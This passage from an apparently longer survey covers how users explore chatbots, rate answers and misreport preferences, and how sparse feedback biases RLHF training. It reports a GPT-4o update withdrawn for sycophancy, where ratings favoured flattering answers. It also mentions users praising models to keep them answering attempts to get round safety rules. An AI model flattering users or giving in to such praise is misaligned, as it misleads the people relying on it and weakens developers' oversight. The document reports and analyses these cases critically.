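Someone with a one-off task and no contact with other users can't free-ride on their exploration, but she also has little reason to look beyond the first acceptable result. In *I Just Need GPT to Refine My Prompts*, Gautam, Bhatia and Chilana (2026) watched 14 casual users and 12 professionals make 3D models with generative tools. The casual users settled for "good enough" results, while the professionals often discarded models that fell short of their standards.

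For the casual user, stopping there may be the right choice, and any loss falls on others. A trial that sets her back four minutes on average would still be worthwhile overall if it improved a later model enough to save 1,000 people a quarter of a second each. Nobody knows whether one conversation among millions has even that much effect.

A team waiting for a colleague to test a coding agent fits the theory of strategic free-riding much better. The members work on the same code, so one result is informative for all of them. Waiting can be sensible, because a failed test could take hours, the others will hear how the colleague's test went, and five people don't need to run the same one. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) proves that someone who watches others use a standard learning method can avoid almost all of the loss that comes from exploring.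 In the cases it covers, her total loss stays below a fixed limit however long she continues. If the colleague would have tested the agent anyway, the team loses little when the others wait.

The harm comes when everybody waits for someone else to run the test, or when the tester stops too soon because she considers only her own benefit. A manager could find out why the others have not run the test by announcing that the colleague will not run it after all. If others then volunteer, they had been free-riding. If nobody does, they may not have thought the test worthwhile or known what the agent could do.

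When a personal assistant learns only from its own user, she gets all the benefit of each trial. If she teaches it how she negotiates, for example, only she gets the later improvement. She can't free-ride on other users' trials, and her own trials have no benefit to others that she could ignore. She may still try too little if she is short-sighted or too pessimistic, as some London commuters probably were.

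When the benefits of trying something are private, people try more, but others can't use what they learn. Hoelzemann and Klein's control treatment, in which participants could not learn from their partners, is a reasonable parallel. Participants who could learn from their partners tried the risky arm less, but they gained more from the shared information than they lost through free-riding. In pairs, they averaged 1,235 points each, compared with 1,031 in the control treatment, although that difference was only marginally significant. In trios, the averages were 1,420 and 981.

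The same would hold for personal assistants to the extent that their users want similar things. A thousand people would each have to discover that the assistant needs a lease's renewal date to plan a negotiation. A developer could avoid some of this repeated effort by letting the assistant adapt to its user immediately and, with permission, training later models on the conversation. The user would then have a private reason to experiment, and other people would still benefit.

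A hobbyist who enjoys testing a model's limits may find failed trials part of the fun. In that case the second premise fails, and she explores without needing to care about anyone else. If hobbyists like her publish their results, even a few of them can do much of the exploring for a large population. The artists in *The Prompt Artists* go further and publish prompt templates with slots that others fill in with their own words.

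But hobbyists choose what to test by what interests them. They may produce thousands of strange buildings and very few lease negotiations.

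## Trying, rating and reporting truthfully: what users do

When a user tries a new kind of request, the developer learns most if the user also reports how it went, and does so truthfully. Trying, reporting and being truthful are separate acts with separate incentives, and only trying is exploration.

### One evening with a chatbot

Suppose the email writer has the chatbot draft two emails, as usual, and gives one a thumbs-down. It was a good email, but she likes shorter ones and hopes a bad rating will push the next model to write them. Then she finally asks for a plan to renegotiate her lease. The plan is good, so she copies it into a document and closes the window without rating it.

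She has explored, but the developer has no rating for the plan and a misleading one for the email. Another user might request only emails all year and rate every one honestly. That user's ratings would be complete and accurate, but the developer would learn nothing from them about negotiation plans.

| Act | What it costs the user | What she gains | What others gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the plan | The risk of wasting 20 minutes | She learns whether the model plans well | They learn it too, if they hear about the result |
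| Rating the plan | A few seconds and some privacy | Almost nothing, because she already knows the plan is good | A very slightly better model later |
| Rating the email honestly | A chance to push the model towards her taste | Nothing | A more accurate record |

### What people try

Laboratory studies suggest that people keep to familiar ways of using AI even when the alternatives are in front of them. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) review four studies they ran between January 2024 and September 2025. Two were of voice assistants for cars, and two were of image generators that let designers type a prompt, sketch or write notes on a picture. Some designers preferred typing because, they said, they were trained in text prompts and confident with them. In one of the car studies, people who weren't sure how to proceed fell back on the sort of command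 they would give a home assistant.

Park and colleagues attribute this to habit and the models' unpredictability. A designer learns little from one trial of sketching, because if the picture is poor she can't tell whether sketching is a bad method, whether she sketched badly, or whether the model would do better on a second attempt. Text prompts also gave more consistent results in one of the studies, so some designers may have been right to prefer them. Free-riding is an unlikely explanation, because a participant gains little by waiting for others in a session that will soon end.

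Preparation seemed to help. Designers used a wider range of methods after a warm-up task that included all three methods. In the car study, a scripted voice example did not prepare people to use an unfamiliar feature. Those who had no time to play with the system first worried about giving "incorrect" input. But this evidence comes from the researchers' notes and interviews, and the studies they compared differed in many other ways. It shows that people rely on familiar methods, but not how often or how much a warm-up would change that.

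*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised experiments. In the first, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the second, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had an AI assistant and had to use it at least once, in any way they liked. Of these, 91% in the first experiment and 83% in the second asked it for at least one complete draft. People with more experience of AI relied more heavily on its suggestions and did not seem to have found more novel ways of using it.

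The experiments also varied what people were paid for. Half competed for a limited number of bonuses for originality, and the rest earned a bonus for technical quality. Among people with the assistant, the originality bonus made the pitches more varied. Their stories also became more varied, but the change was not statistically significant. People offered the originality bonus spent up to 50% more time writing prompts for their stories, without a matching gain in variety. Much of the variety seems to have come from people's own editing. A private reward for originality therefore changed what people did with the assistant's answers at least as much as what they asked for.

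Participants in these experiments worked alone in a window they could not leave, so they could not free-ride on others. They had up to 20 minutes for a story and nine for a pitch. Lack of time could explain why so many wanted a full draft, though a full draft may also have been the most useful thing to ask for.

At work, people have colleagues to learn from. The 19 workers whom Xia and colleagues interviewed in the winter of 2024–25 often described discovering a use they had not known about. One had used ChatGPT only for text before finding out that it could also make images and analyse data. A professor learned of new uses from LinkedIn posts she happened to come across. A software engineer said that people who explore alone learn the parts they find interesting and may miss others. These accounts fit ignorance better than free-riding, because people can't wait for others to test a use they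 have never thought of.

Another interviewee, whose employer had provided an AI search tool for internal documents, thought that learning more than how to submit a query would be "a massive waste of my time". He may have been right about his own time, but like Tess in the earlier example, he considered the effect on himself and did not mention what colleagues might learn. The finding closest to free-riding is that interviewees relied on colleagues' experience. However, the worker who found it quicker when several people tried a tool was describing a team that divided up the trials, rather than one where everybody waited.

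Usage records have even more possible explanations. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that more than 10,000 developers at Google used between March and May 2025. The median user made only about ten requests in nine weeks. So few requests leave little room to explore, but a developer might make few because she is busy, prefers another tool or has already found the one use that helps her. A count of requests also doesn't show how many kinds of task people tried.

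### Who leaves a rating

To study feedback, Nam and colleagues randomly sampled 372 developers who had made more than ten requests. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns (0.6%), and 2% of conversations contained a rating. Even if each rating had come from a different person, more than 170 of the developers would have left none in nine weeks. Nam and colleagues attribute this to developers not being motivated to interrupt their work.

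The economics of rating support that explanation. A public good benefits people whether or not they contributed to it, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. An improvement to a model is close to a public good for its users. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rating takes three seconds and improves the next model enough to save each of ten million users a millionth of a second. The rating saves ten seconds in total, so it is worthwhile for users as a group, but the person who gives it spends three seconds and gets back a millionth of a second.

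Trying something new teaches the user something she can use again, so planning ahead can make a trial worthwhile to her, as it did for the email writer with nine more negotiations to come. Planning ahead doesn't give her a reason to rate the answer, because she already knows whether she liked it. Rating it may also reduce her privacy, since the developer may then train on the whole conversation.

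Users do have a selfish reason to type complaints into the conversation. A user who writes "make it shorter" gets a shorter email within seconds. Complaints should therefore be common and both praise and thumbs ratings rare, which is the pattern at Google. An automatic classifier judged about 7% of turns to be negative in tone and about 1% positive. Nam and colleagues suggest that people often have to ask for a correction to get a better answer, but seldom need to say that an answer was good.

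Estimates of how often people give feedback in conversation vary widely. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset called WildFeedback, in which fewer than 4% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained any. Jin and colleagues found feedback in more than a quarter of users' messages. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand, counting rephrased requests and demands for clarification as feedback, and found it in more than half of the messages that came later in a conversation.

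Part of the difference may come from how researchers detect feedback. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label the same conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A dataset built with an automatic detector may therefore miss much of the feedback users give.

Difficulty also discourages people from giving feedback. Sharma and colleagues draw on research in organisations, where people give detailed feedback only if they expect the benefits to outweigh the mental effort, time and social downsides. They interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and found that they had trouble sharing context, checking answers and saying what was wrong. They then had 20 people do two tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with a version redesigned to reduce these problems. People gave more and better feedback with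 the redesigned version. The redesign made feedback easier to give but didn't change who would benefit from a better model later, so at least part of the shortage can be fixed without making people more public-spirited.

Much less is known about how people who rate differ from those who don't. Nam and colleagues did not compare the two groups, but they found that developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next (a correlation of 0.15). Some dissatisfied users may therefore leave rather than keep giving feedback.

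People who praise an answer may also have made unusual requests. Liu and colleagues examined conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where people compare models. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. They were also better written than average in WildChat, but worse written in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Many of these LMSYS requests were attempts to get round a model's safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. A developer who simply trained a model to repeat answers that users had praised would reinforce some of the answers to these attempts.

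### When feedback in conversations helps training

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints make useful training data. They took requests where the user had complained about the first answer and had GPT-4o-mini answer them again in two ways, either from the original request alone or with the old answer and the complaint as well. They trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of the new answers at a time.

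The table compares results on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions that people wrote for the test, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both, but their scales are not comparable.

| Source of the requests and model trained | MT-Bench: without complaint → with complaint | WildBench: without complaint → with complaint |
|---|---|---|
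| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the complex ones. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer for the harm is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained on answers that incorporate later complaints learns to guess what users want but haven't said, so it may follow clear instructions less closely.

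Complaints were not a good guide to which requests to train on, either. When GPT-4o-mini answered a random sample of requests instead, the trained models did at least as well on WildBench in every case, though the difference was sometimes negligible. A simpler method, which makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely, also had mixed results. It lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat.

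Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to be very useful. They asked two models to improve 1,000 answers that real users had criticised, with and without showing them the criticism. Seeing the criticism raised the share of answers in which the model fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. For a cleaner test, they took 500 good answers and made four faulty versions of each, with a different kind of error in each version. In that test, feedback raised the success rate from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one.

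They argue that evaluations miss this benefit because AI models do the judging. From the real conversations, they selected cases where only the version written with feedback fixed the problem. An AI judge comparing the two versions preferred the fixed one just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. A model that can't find an error by itself also seems worse at detecting when someone else has corrected it. An AI model also scored the tests Liu and colleagues used, so those tests may have missed some of the benefit of feedback.

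This doesn't overturn the training results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured whether feedback helps a model revise one answer, and did not train a model on the revisions. Their measure also favours revisions written with the feedback, because it is based on whether the revision followed that feedback. For the real conversations, human reviewers agreed with the automatic verdicts only slightly more often than chance.

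Their work also suggests why feedback can improve one conversation without improving the model for everyone. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, a vegan recipe is the right revision for her, but the model shouldn't learn to give one to everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model to select the complaints that would apply to anyone making the same request, and only 47.9% qualified. Jin and colleagues likewise lost most of their improvement when they stopped filtering out poor rewrites. Feedback from conversations therefore seems to help training mainly when developers first separate mistakes that matter to everyone from one person's preferences.

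### Honest ratings and a sycophantic model

Ratings can mislead a developer even if users explore widely and report honestly. By OpenAI's account, the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 is an example. OpenAI believes that the thumbs ratings it had added to training, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings also sometimes favour agreeable answers.

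Users' reactions also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The small group who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' favourable reactions. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

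Users can favor flattering answers even when they explore widely and rate honestly. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may be reporting exactly how she feels, but she rates it when she reads it, and some of its effects appear later. The email writer could sincerely approve of a plan that praises her bargaining position, then find out a month later that her landlord doesn't see it that way. If she had tried ten new kinds of request, she might have approved of flattery in all of them.

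The case is weaker evidence about how much harm the ratings did. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and said several changes might have contributed, including better use of memory and fresher data. It did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the ratings.

### Why a rater might exaggerate

A rater who wants to influence the result may have a reason to lie. Suppose Ivy, Jon and Kim rate an answer from 0 to 10, and the developer trains on the average. Their honest ratings are 7, 5 and 3, which average 5. Each wants the average to be as close as possible to their own opinion. If Ivy reports 10 and the others stay honest, the average rises to 6, which she prefers. But Kim can bring it back to 5 by reporting 0. The average is then the same as if everyone had been honest, but two of the three ratings are false and the group looks far more divided than it is.

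Using the median, or middle rating, would solve the problem in this example. The median of 7, 5 and 3 is 5, and it stays at 5 if Ivy reports 10. She could move it only by reporting less than 5, which would take it further from her own opinion. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, and it gives an expert no more influence than a careless rater.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, analysed raters who want influence over many rounds. Each rater has a private belief about the probability that one answer is better than another, but may report a different probability. The developer combines the reports into a weighted average. It later learns from customers' experience which answer was better, and can change the weights. Regret here is the squared error of the combined reports minus that of the most accurate single rater,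 summed over all rounds.

If every rater always has the same weight, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the developer never learns to rely on the most accurate rater. Using the median has the same weakness, and in this model it doesn't even ensure honesty, because each rater wants the developer to choose the number they reported. The raters all end up reporting the same number, which may not match any rater's real opinion.

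Carelessly adjusting the weights can also encourage raters to lie. A later paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), gives an example. Suppose a rater's next weight is 1 if her report was within 0.2 of the outcome (1 if the first answer is better, 0 if not), 0.5 if it was further away but within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. She believes there is a 60% chance that the first answer is better. If she reports 0.6, she gets a weight of 0.5 when she is right and 0 when she is wrong, so her expected weight is 0.3. If she exaggerates and reports 0.8, she gets a weight of 1 when she is right and 0 when she is wrong, which doubles her expected weight to 0.6.

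Both papers propose the same remedy, which is to reduce each rater's weight according to the square of her error:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × (report − outcome)²)

The developer averages the squared error over all the comparisons in a round, and α sets how fast weights fall. For the rater who believes 60%, an honest report of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²). Reporting 0.8 raises it to 0.28 (0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8²). The expected error is always smallest when the report equals the belief, so she does best by reporting honestly.

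Hao and Duan proved that with a suitable α, the total regret over T rounds with N raters is at most

3 × √(T × ln N / 2)

With five raters, this allows an average regret of 0.27 per round over 100 rounds, but only 0.027 over 10,000. According to the later paper, an accurate newcomer can overtake an established rater, and a version of the method works when only one rater responds in each round.

The remedy depends on finding out later which answer was better. The 2026 paper uses traffic reports as an example, because road sensors eventually show whether a route was congested. No similar measurement would show whether a negotiation plan should have been blunter. The raters in both papers also want their ratings to carry weight as an end in itself, whereas the email writer who marks down a good email wants the model to write shorter emails.

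### The price of making honesty the best policy

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters who care how the trained model behaves. The k raters have different tastes and each compares pairs of answers. The developer wants the model that benefits them most on average. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting her tastes, whatever the others report.

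The existing methods they examined were not strategyproof. For one of them, they proved that a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case, even with plenty of data. In their example, a rater who disagrees strongly with all the others gains control of the result by pretending to care a great deal about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody, including her.

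In the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of raters. That is a third with three raters and a thousandth with a thousand. The proof uses a classic voting theorem. Roughly, if honesty is always the best choice for every voter, the voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater can leave the rest with nothing, and the two fixed options may both be bad for everyone. More data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the incentives and not from uncertainty about people's tastes.

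The researchers avoid this result by accepting a small incentive to lie and assuming, roughly, that the developer can adjust each relevant feature of the model's answers independently. Their method estimates each rater's tastes separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under a cautious reading of those medians. The upper bound on what a rater could gain by lying halves when she makes four times as many comparisons. The outcome also approaches the best possible one as the number of raters and the number of comparisons per rater both grow, provided the comparisons per rater grow fast enough relative to the number of raters.

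The bound on what a rater can gain by lying also requires her comparisons to cover the full range of ways the model might behave. Someone who has compared only emails provides little information about her taste in negotiation plans, so the method puts a looser bound on what she could gain by misreporting it. Under-exploration could therefore weaken the incentive for honesty, even though trying the model's options and reporting preferences truthfully are separate acts.

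These results are all about models of raters, so they don't show how often AI users lie. As evidence that people misreport, Hao and Duan cite weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain and online workers who answer screening questions falsely to get better-paid tasks. The users who praised models for breaking safety rules come closer to giving strategic feedback on AI, but they were trying to influence the next answer rather than how a later model would be trained.

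An ordinary user of a popular chatbot has little to gain by exaggerating. If a million people rate an answer and Ivy reports 10 instead of 7, she moves the average by three millionths of a point. For the same reason, she has little reason to rate at all. Exaggeration matters more when few people rate, as in a small paid team or for a kind of request that hardly anyone has tried.

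## What under-exploration does to preference data

If users rarely ask a chatbot for negotiation plans, the phrase "biased toward well-known behaviours" could describe four different problems with the preference data. The data may contain too few comparisons to give a reliable estimate of how good the plans are. The few people who asked for them may be unusual. People may have stopped asking after getting poor plans by chance. Or the trained model may produce such plans less often, so that they attract even less feedback. These problems need different remedies, and unusual volunteers can make the plans look better than they are.

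### Too few comparisons

Coverage is how well a dataset represents the requests and responses on which people will judge the trained model. Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, and only 20 of them set an unfamiliar behaviour, such as offering a negotiation plan, against the usual kind of answer. Users in general would prefer the unfamiliar behaviour 60% of the time. In a random sample of n comparisons, the measured share has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of

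√(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

The standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 comparisons, and at most 0.5 points for a question that can be answered using all the other 9,980.

The estimate from 20 comparisons is imprecise but not biased, since it would average 60% over many such datasets. But the developer has only one dataset, which has a 13% chance of showing a majority against the unfamiliar behaviour and a 12% chance of showing a tie. A developer who keeps the usual answer unless the new one wins a majority would make the wrong choice about a quarter of the time. The familiar answer's advantage comes from this rule. About 100 comparisons would put 60% two standard errors above an even split.

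How much a comparison reveals also depends on the alternative. Suppose a good plan has a reward of 6, a decent one 5 and a useless one 0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the good plan beats the useless one 99.8% of the time and the decent plan beats it 99.3% of the time. Telling the good plan from the decent one would take thousands of such comparisons, but far fewer direct ones, because the good plan wins 73% of those. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, identify one-sided comparisons, like those with the useless plan, as the reason earlier methods can need a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

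### Unusual volunteers

A myopic user tries an unfamiliar behaviour only if she expects it to suit her, so the people who try it are likely to be those who like it most. Suppose 10% of users are enthusiasts who prefer the behaviour 80% of the time, and the rest prefer it 50% of the time. The overall preference rate is 53% (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50%), but if only enthusiasts try the behaviour, the rate in the data is 80%. Collecting another 10,000 comparisons from enthusiasts would make the developer more confident in the 80% figure without bringing it closer to 53%.

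In this example, under-exploration favours the unfamiliar behaviour. The opposite can happen, for instance, if the first people to request negotiation plans are professional negotiators who notice every mistake. The direction of the error is therefore uncertain in practice.

The 80% figure is right if the model will offer plans only to people who ask for them, and those people are all enthusiasts. It becomes misleading when the developer uses it to change the model's answers for everyone.

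### Giving up after bad luck

Suppose an option succeeds 60% of the time, and people abandon it for good if their first two tries both fail. This happens to 16% of people (0.4 × 0.4), and their recorded success rate stays at zero. The other 84% keep using the option, and their recorded rate settles near 60%. The average recorded rate is therefore about 50% (0.84 × 0.6), even though everyone reported truthfully.

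Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general version of this result for cases where earlier results influence which option people try next. They assumed that better past results for an option never make people less likely to choose it, other things being equal, and that when people pass over an option, its past results don't affect which of the others they choose. Under these conditions, the average recorded for each option is, in expectation, no higher than its true average. It is lower whenever the number of trials an option receives depends on its own results.

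This happens because early results affect how many more trials an option gets. Lucky early results lead to more trials, which pull the option's average back down towards the truth. After unlucky ones, the option gets fewer trials, so its average tends to stay too low.

Nie and colleagues work out the size of the bias in a small case. People try two options once each and then give a third trial to whichever did better, or to the first option if they tied. If the true success rates are μ₁ and μ₂, the errors in the recorded averages are, in expectation,

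first option: −½ × μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

second option: −½ × μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁)

When two options have success rates of 70% and 50%, their recorded averages are 64.75% and 46.25%. Both look worse than they are, including the one people are more likely to choose. In simulations, an algorithm that kept returning to options with few trials eventually removed the underestimate for the best option. A greedy algorithm did not, because it sometimes stopped choosing the best option after poor results.

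Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) warn in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that this theorem covers only a fixed option at a fixed time. Estimates can be too high if people stop collecting data when results look good, or report the option with the best results. If a team tests a feature that works 60% of the time and stops at the first success, the recorded success rate will average 77%. Similarly, if users prefer each of ten unfamiliar behaviours 60% of the time and the developer has 20 comparisons for each, the behaviour with the best results will show a preference rate of about 76% on average.

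In the same paper, Shin and colleagues also prove that an option's expected number of successes equals its true success rate times its expected number of trials, even when people choose and stop in response to results. This limits how much bad luck can distort a large dataset. Suppose negotiation plans succeed 60% of the time, and each of 1,000 users would try them ten times but gives up if the first two fail. The developer can expect 5,232 successes in 8,720 trials, which is exactly 60%. Users who give up contribute only two failures each, so they lower the pooled success rate much less than they lower the average of users' individual rates.

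The downward bias is therefore mainly a danger when a whole population relies on one shared record and gives up together, as in the models of social learning. Chatbot users mostly keep separate records because they don't see each other's conversations. If plans work better for some users than for others, their decisions to stop can even raise the pooled success rate. For example, if plans succeed 80% of the time for half of the 1,000 users and 40% for the other half, the second group gives up more often, and the pooled rate is 63%, above the 60% average across users.

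### What a reward model does where data are missing

A reward model has to extrapolate where it had no training data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on responses from the newly trained language model. The gap can be large because training changes what the language model writes, and its new responses can have styles, lengths and formats that were rare in the preference data.

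*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where extrapolation can succeed. There are three possible responses, and the second is exactly halfway between the others in the features that determine the reward. For example, the first might be a plain email to a landlord, the second an email with some bargaining advice, and the third a full negotiation plan. If users prefer the second to the first 60% of the time, its reward is higher by 0.41. The full plan is twice as far from the plain email as the second response is, so a linear reward model would score it 0.81 higher than the plain email and predict that 69% of users would prefer it, although nobody has compared the two.

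That prediction is correct if every step towards a full plan adds the same value, but not if users like a little advice and don't want three pages of it. A reward model fitted to people who like short emails may score a good plan too low because it is long, and one fitted to people who like detailed answers may score a bad plan too high for the same reason.

Tests confirm that reward models score unfamiliar material unreliably. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites experiments in which scores varied much more on unfamiliar subjects than on familiar ones. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on requests where different users want different styles of answer, and the best model picked the right response only 49% of the time. Neither source shows that reward models consistently underrate unfamiliar responses. Missing data therefore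 make a score uncertain, and whether it is too high or too low depends on which features the reward model has learned to use.

### Coverage in the theory of fixed data

Song and colleagues measure coverage with a ratio. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained model gives response y to request x, and let μ(y|x) be the probability of that response in the process that generated the dataset. The coverage ratio is

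C = the largest value of π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

A smaller ratio C means better coverage. If the trained model would offer a plan in 10% of its answers about leases, but the process that produced the dataset did so in only 0.1%, C is at least 100. Song and colleagues proved that the performance lost through errors in the learned reward is at most proportional to C × √ε, where ε is the average squared error on responses like those in the dataset. If C rises from 1 to 100, ε must be 10,000 times smaller to keep the same guarantee.

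The coverage that preference data needs depends on the training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs data covering every response that any candidate model might give. Methods that fit a reward model, let the language model write new responses, and penalise it for changing too much need data covering only the responses of models fairly close to the starting one.

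Their proof for DPO uses three responses, of which the data cover only two. A model can fit the data almost perfectly while giving both covered responses slightly too little probability and the remainder to the third. If the error in the implied rewards is a tenth of the setting that controls the strength of DPO's penalty, the third response gets nearly 10% of the probability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that DPO's implied reward is undefined for a response that the starting model would never give, and poorly calibrated for one it would rarely give. Missing data can therefore push a model towards responses that nobody has checked.

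Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) showed in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that there is a limit to how quickly a method can improve if it relies only on a fixed set of comparisons of the starting model's responses. In the worst case, its error shrinks no faster than in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is a closely related measure of coverage that is larger when coverage is worse. Ten times worse coverage therefore requires about ten times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

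These theorems concern responses to requests that people make. Song and colleagues take the largest ratio only over requests with a positive probability. If nobody asks about leases, lease requests drop out of the calculation, and a dataset about emails can have perfect coverage by this measure. Developers can therefore use the theorems to learn that they need more varied answers to an existing request, but not to discover useful requests that users have never made.

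### Why a penalty for change preserves habits

Because reward models make mistakes on unfamiliar responses, developers usually limit how far training can move the language model from a reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training. They maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from the model in training, where π is its probability of giving a response and π_ref is the reference model's probability. A larger β means a stronger penalty. The best solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For two competing responses, this means

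new odds = reference odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the reference model's tendencies therefore persist even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. The table applies the formula to a case with two possible responses, one of which users prefer 60% of the time.

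| Strength of the penalty (β) | Final share if the response starts at 1% | Final share if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.1% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 97% | nearly 100% |

Most users prefer one response, but with a penalty weight of β = 1, the model gives it only 1.5% of the time because the reference model rarely gave it. Weakening the penalty removes the familiar response's advantage, but the majority's choice then displaces the minority's. The model never gives a response that the reference model never gave, however much users would like it.

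Xiao and colleagues propose replacing most of the penalty with a reward for variety, so that each response's share of the output matches its popularity. With the open model Llama-2-7B, this reduced their measure of the mismatch between the model's choices and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. They still used the reference model to identify which responses were normal text. Without it, a smaller model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is, rose from about 7 to more than 2,300. The penalty therefore helps keep the text normal as well as preserving habits.

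The KL penalty can also protect rare behaviour. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best solution raises or lowers a response's probability by at most a factor of exp(1/β). With β = 1, a response that starts at 1% ends between 0.37% and 2.7%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a related proof that the best solution never removes a response entirely if the reference model could give it.

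Actual training can fall short of that solution. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that a stronger penalty sharply reduced the usual KL divergence but was much less effective on a measure that detects lost behaviours. The usual divergence averages over responses the model still gives, so it doesn't directly penalise losing a valid response.

### When less feedback leads to less feedback

Some developers repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the latest model's responses in each round. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons per round, sets β = 1 and uses each trained model as the next reference model. Suppose also that a behaviour appears in 1% of responses and that users' true rate of preferring it to its alternative is 60%. About 20 of the 1,000 comparisons will pair the behaviour with its alternative.

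If 12 of the 20 comparisons favour the behaviour, its share rises to 1.5%, and the next round should include about 29 comparisons of it. If only eight favour it, its share falls to 0.67%, and the next round should include about 13. An unlucky round therefore leaves less evidence to correct the mistake, while a lucky round leaves more. Nie and colleagues describe this asymmetry, but here the model's own output determines how many trials the behaviour gets.

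The loop doesn't always suppress rare behaviour. If every round measured the preference correctly, its share would pass one-half after 12 rounds. Kim and colleagues proved that with large enough batches of comparisons, each round moves the model towards the best solution and makes the next round's data more informative. The number of comparisons needed then grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. With fixed data, halving the error, by their measure, takes about four times as many comparisons.

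The proof assumes a fixed mix of requests. A real user who gets poor plans may stop asking for them, which leaves less evidence about plans, even in large batches. The loop is therefore most dangerous for requests that are already rare and easily abandoned.

Evidence from real use is indirect. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a year of users' messages in WildChat. They grouped the concepts in the messages into a tree of related ideas and measured how widely each period's concepts were spread across it. They tested whether the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of GPT. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, the trend in their main measure turned downwards at all three switches they could test.

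Other results were mixed. Over the whole year, diversity on this measure fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six estimates pointed to less diversity after new versions, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and are not certain why diversity fell. They measured what users wrote, so the study doesn't show that preference data became narrower or that training on such data caused the decline.

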